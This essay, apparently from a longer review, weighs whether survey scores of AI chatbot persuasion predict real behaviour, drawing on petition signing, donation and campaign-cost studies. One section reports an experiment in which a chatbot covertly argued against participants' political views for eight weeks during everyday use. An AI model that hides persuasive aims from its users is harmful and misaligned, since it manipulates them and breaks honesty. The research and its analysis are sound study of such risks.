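In the second experiment, each strategy had about 1,000 participants. Reliability was about 0.69 for signing and probably around 0.9 for attitudes, because the effects on attitudes ranged widely, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of these reliabilities, about 0.8, corrects for measurement noise and raises it only from 0.18 to 0.23.

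The first experiment had only about 430 people per condition. If the conditions' true effects on signing varied about as much as those of the later strategies, the reliability for signing would be a little under one half, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.4. The first result is therefore weaker evidence than you would expect from its larger number of conditions.

Another source of error should instead push the observed correlation up. The same participants supplied the attitude ratings and the signatures, so a condition that happened to get more enthusiastic people would probably score high on both.

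The results for the information strategy are more convincing than either correlation. In the second experiment, its effect on signing was 4 pp below the average of the other seven strategies, a difference of about two and a half standard errors, and the researchers had planned this comparison in advance. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the petition raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions, but they raised signing by about 12 pp, compared with 13 pp for the others. So the information strategy's lead on attitudes did not carry over to signing in either experiment, and the two had different participants.

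### Signing inside a paid survey

Signing is also subject to demand effects. Participants were earning about £12 an hour, a chatbot in the study had just urged them to sign, and the form opened from within the survey. The control group saw the same form without the chatbot's request, so comparing the groups doesn't remove the pressure from that request.

Participants who signed gave an organisation their real name and agreed to get its emails, which should discourage people from signing just to be cooperative. But this is a small commitment, and some may have signed for that reason anyway and ignored the emails. One way to investigate would be to compare how many of them opened later messages or unsubscribed with the rates among people who signed without talking to a chatbot.

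Whether a signature given out of courtesy counts as an artifact depends on what the campaign wants. An organisation that needs 100,000 names can use it. One strategy, commitment escalation, raised signing by 20.6 pp by leading people from shared values to explicit pledges, so that signing would seem consistent. The wish to look consistent would distort answers in an opinion survey, but here it produced the signatures the campaign wanted. The more relevant concern is whether people would also sign if nobody were paying them to talk to the chatbot.

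### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

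Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size and the analysis accounted for earlier answers, the standard error on the attitude measure would be roughly 0.03. The covert effect on attitudes could then easily be zero, but it is very unlikely to be above 0.1.

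It would be a mistake to read the difference between 0.36 and 0.034 as the size of the demand effect, because the two treatments differed in several ways:

- **Exposure.** Everyone in the open conversation heard the arguments, but people who used the covert chatbot for recipes or homework may never have raised the policy.
- **Attention.** A person who asks a chatbot for help with a budget may skim past a remark about economic policy, while someone in a conversation about the policy has to respond to it.
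- **Timing.** The covert arguments came at various points over eight weeks, so some had time to fade. The open conversation came at the end.
- **Demand.** People in the open conversation could tell which answer would count as a success, and the covert group had much less reason to guess.

Exposure and timing alone could explain the gap. Suppose the policy came up for only one person in five and half of the effect had faded by the final survey. An argument as strong as the open conversation would then move the group's average by $0.36 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.036$ standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. Half is a reasonable guess because *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of a chatbot's effect on immigration attitudes remained after five weeks.

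But demand effects could also explain most of it. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, explicitly asking participants for a favour moved their answers by about 0.3 standard deviations in one direction. An effect of that size in the open conversation would leave only 0.06 of the 0.36 as genuine persuasion. Stating the researchers' aim has had much smaller effects, so a demand effect that large seems less likely, but the field experiment can't rule it out.

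Kalla emphasises exposure, arguing that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That conclusion holds even if all of the 0.36 reflected real changes of mind.

### When participants know the aim

Experiments that vary what participants know about the chatbot's purpose come closer to isolating demand effects. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning, and the estimated difference from the standard conversation was −1.8 points (interval −6.1 to 2.5).

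Another version removed the instruction to persuade and left the AI to provide relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. But when the AI had to argue without facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. If people had mainly been trying to please a persuasive chatbot, the effect should have depended more on the instruction to persuade and less on the facts. Still, people may feel able to report a change of mind only when the AI has given them a respectable reason for it.

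By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the measured shift halved when they disclosed a chatbot's intent. Their chatbot was campaigning for a policy, and people may be warier of a campaigner than of an AI that corrects factual claims. Participants also differed in how strongly they agreed that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, with a mean of 4.87 on a seven-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.74. The aim of a persuasive chatbot may therefore be less obvious than it seems, and some messages may reveal it more clearly than others.

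Chen and colleagues' study is an indirect test of courtesy. They compared the chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

The chatbot's effect didn't fall further than the video's by the follow-up, as it should have if people had been more polite to the chatbot than to the video. A chatbot that claimed to be human also did no better than one that identified itself as an AI. Both results suggest that courtesy didn't inflate the chatbot's effect, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a courtesy effect of a couple of points on a 0–100 scale. About a third of the participants also didn't return for the follow-up.

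### AI against skilled humans

The 2026 comparison between AI and expert humans is the best evidence that messages with high survey scores can also change behaviour. In its final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and 18 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm ask people for donations to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising real money. It had also beaten professional canvassers at changing political attitudes, as measured by surveys.

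Artifacts alone don't explain these results well. The AI and human persuaders had the same goal, and their participants answered the same questions, so any shared demand effect cancels out. The AI's advantage also depended on how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for elite debaters. When the researchers limited it to short replies at human speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. This suggests that people responded to the content, though reading many arguments could also make people feel obliged to concede a few points.

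Like the signatures, the donations came from participants in a paid study, and the AI may simply have been more insistent than a canvasser. Agreement between the two rankings also doesn't show that survey scores predict the size of a behavioural effect. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the AI's advantage over canvassers on attitudes at about 5 percentage points. The AI's total effect was about 14 points, so it was perhaps one and a half times as effective as the canvassers on attitudes but over three times as effective on donations.

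The study also selected people by survey score. Before the main comparison, 1,154 online workers competed in a four-round tournament to change strangers' answers, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to take part in the comparison. These winners later moved new participants by 7.2 pp, compared with 4.7 pp for ordinary workers. Luck in the tournament can't explain this gain, because it appeared with new participants. But the winners also had three hours of practice, four days' notice and much better pay, so selection explains only part of the gain. They didn't take part in the donation experiment, so the study doesn't show whether their advantage extended beyond the survey.

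The survey results clearly distinguished AI from debaters and debaters from ordinary workers, but differences between individuals within a group were much harder to detect. After shrinkage, the best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, barely above the 9.7 pp average for the coached debaters, so the results were little help in choosing between two debaters.

### How much survives in a campaign

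A campaign also has to get people to pay attention to the message. Chen and colleagues described to 12 academics and campaign practitioners a video that raised support for an immigration policy by 16 pp in a survey. They asked what share of that effect would remain one day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, or a bit over 2 pp, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

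These are experts' guesses about a video, so they don't measure the artifact in chatbot scores. They combine the effects of poor attention, fading over a day, a different audience and the loss of any demand effect, so a campaign could lose 86% of a survey effect even if the survey had measured opinions perfectly.

A discount matters for choosing between messages only if it differs between them. To compare costs, Chen and colleagues assumed that ads would keep only 1% of their survey effect, the lowest of the 12 answers, and that chatbots would keep all of theirs. Both had a survey effect of about 5 percentage points after a month. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions.

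| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter, YouTube ad | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot via unpaid invitation | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot via paid survey site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for ads, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $74 | $48 |
| 14% for ads, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $74 | $48 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $530 | $340 |

Using the median expert's figure makes the ad by far the cheapest option instead of the most expensive. So two messages with the same survey score can differ more than tenfold in value once the cost of reaching people is included.

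Few people talk to a campaign chatbot voluntarily. When Chen and colleagues advertised theirs on Meta's platforms, the ads reached 14,523 accounts, and 55 people sent it at least one message. Offering a dollar helped, but in 59% of the resulting conversations the user wrote nothing. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections in which 1.7% of voters replied to texts from an AI. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

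Differences in attention could reverse a ranking even if the survey had no artifacts. Suppose a long, factual chat moves the people who finish it by 14 pp, and a short one moves them by 10 pp. In a paid survey, nearly everyone finishes both, so the long chat wins. If 2% of voters would finish the long chat on their phones and 4% would finish the short one, a campaign would gain 0.28 pp from the long chat and 0.40 pp from the short one. The dense, factual style that does best in surveys may be especially prone to this reversal because it gives people so much to read.

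### What a tester gains by ranking on survey answers

The petition results allow a rough estimate of how useful attitude scores would be to a campaign that wants signatures. If both sets of effects follow bell curves, picking the strategy with the highest attitude score should raise signing above the average strategy's level by

$$\text{expected gain} = r \times z_n \times \sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the strategies' true effects on signing, and $r$ is the correlation between those effects and the measured attitude scores. For eight strategies, $z_n$ is 1.42. The second experiment suggests that $\sigma$ is about 2.2 pp and that $r$ is about 0.22 after correcting for noise in the signing estimates. The expected gain from choosing by attitude scores is therefore about 0.7 pp, compared with about 2.5 pp from choosing by the signing results.

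The interval around the correlation is so wide that the gain from attitude scores could be anywhere from −2 to almost 3 percentage points. The estimate also describes strategies in general, but the information strategy did worse than expected from its attitude score, so a tester who chose it would have lost signatures.

Survey scores therefore seem useful for spotting large differences in persuasiveness, such as the one between AI and human canvassers. It is doubtful that they can show which of several good AI strategies will get the most people to act. There is even less evidence that they help in choosing between individual messages, because these experiments average over hundreds of conversations within each strategy.

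None of these studies isolates how much demand effects vary across messages. Doing that would require something like the two-instrument method, with many messages for the same policy and a second measure of opinion rather than of willingness to act.
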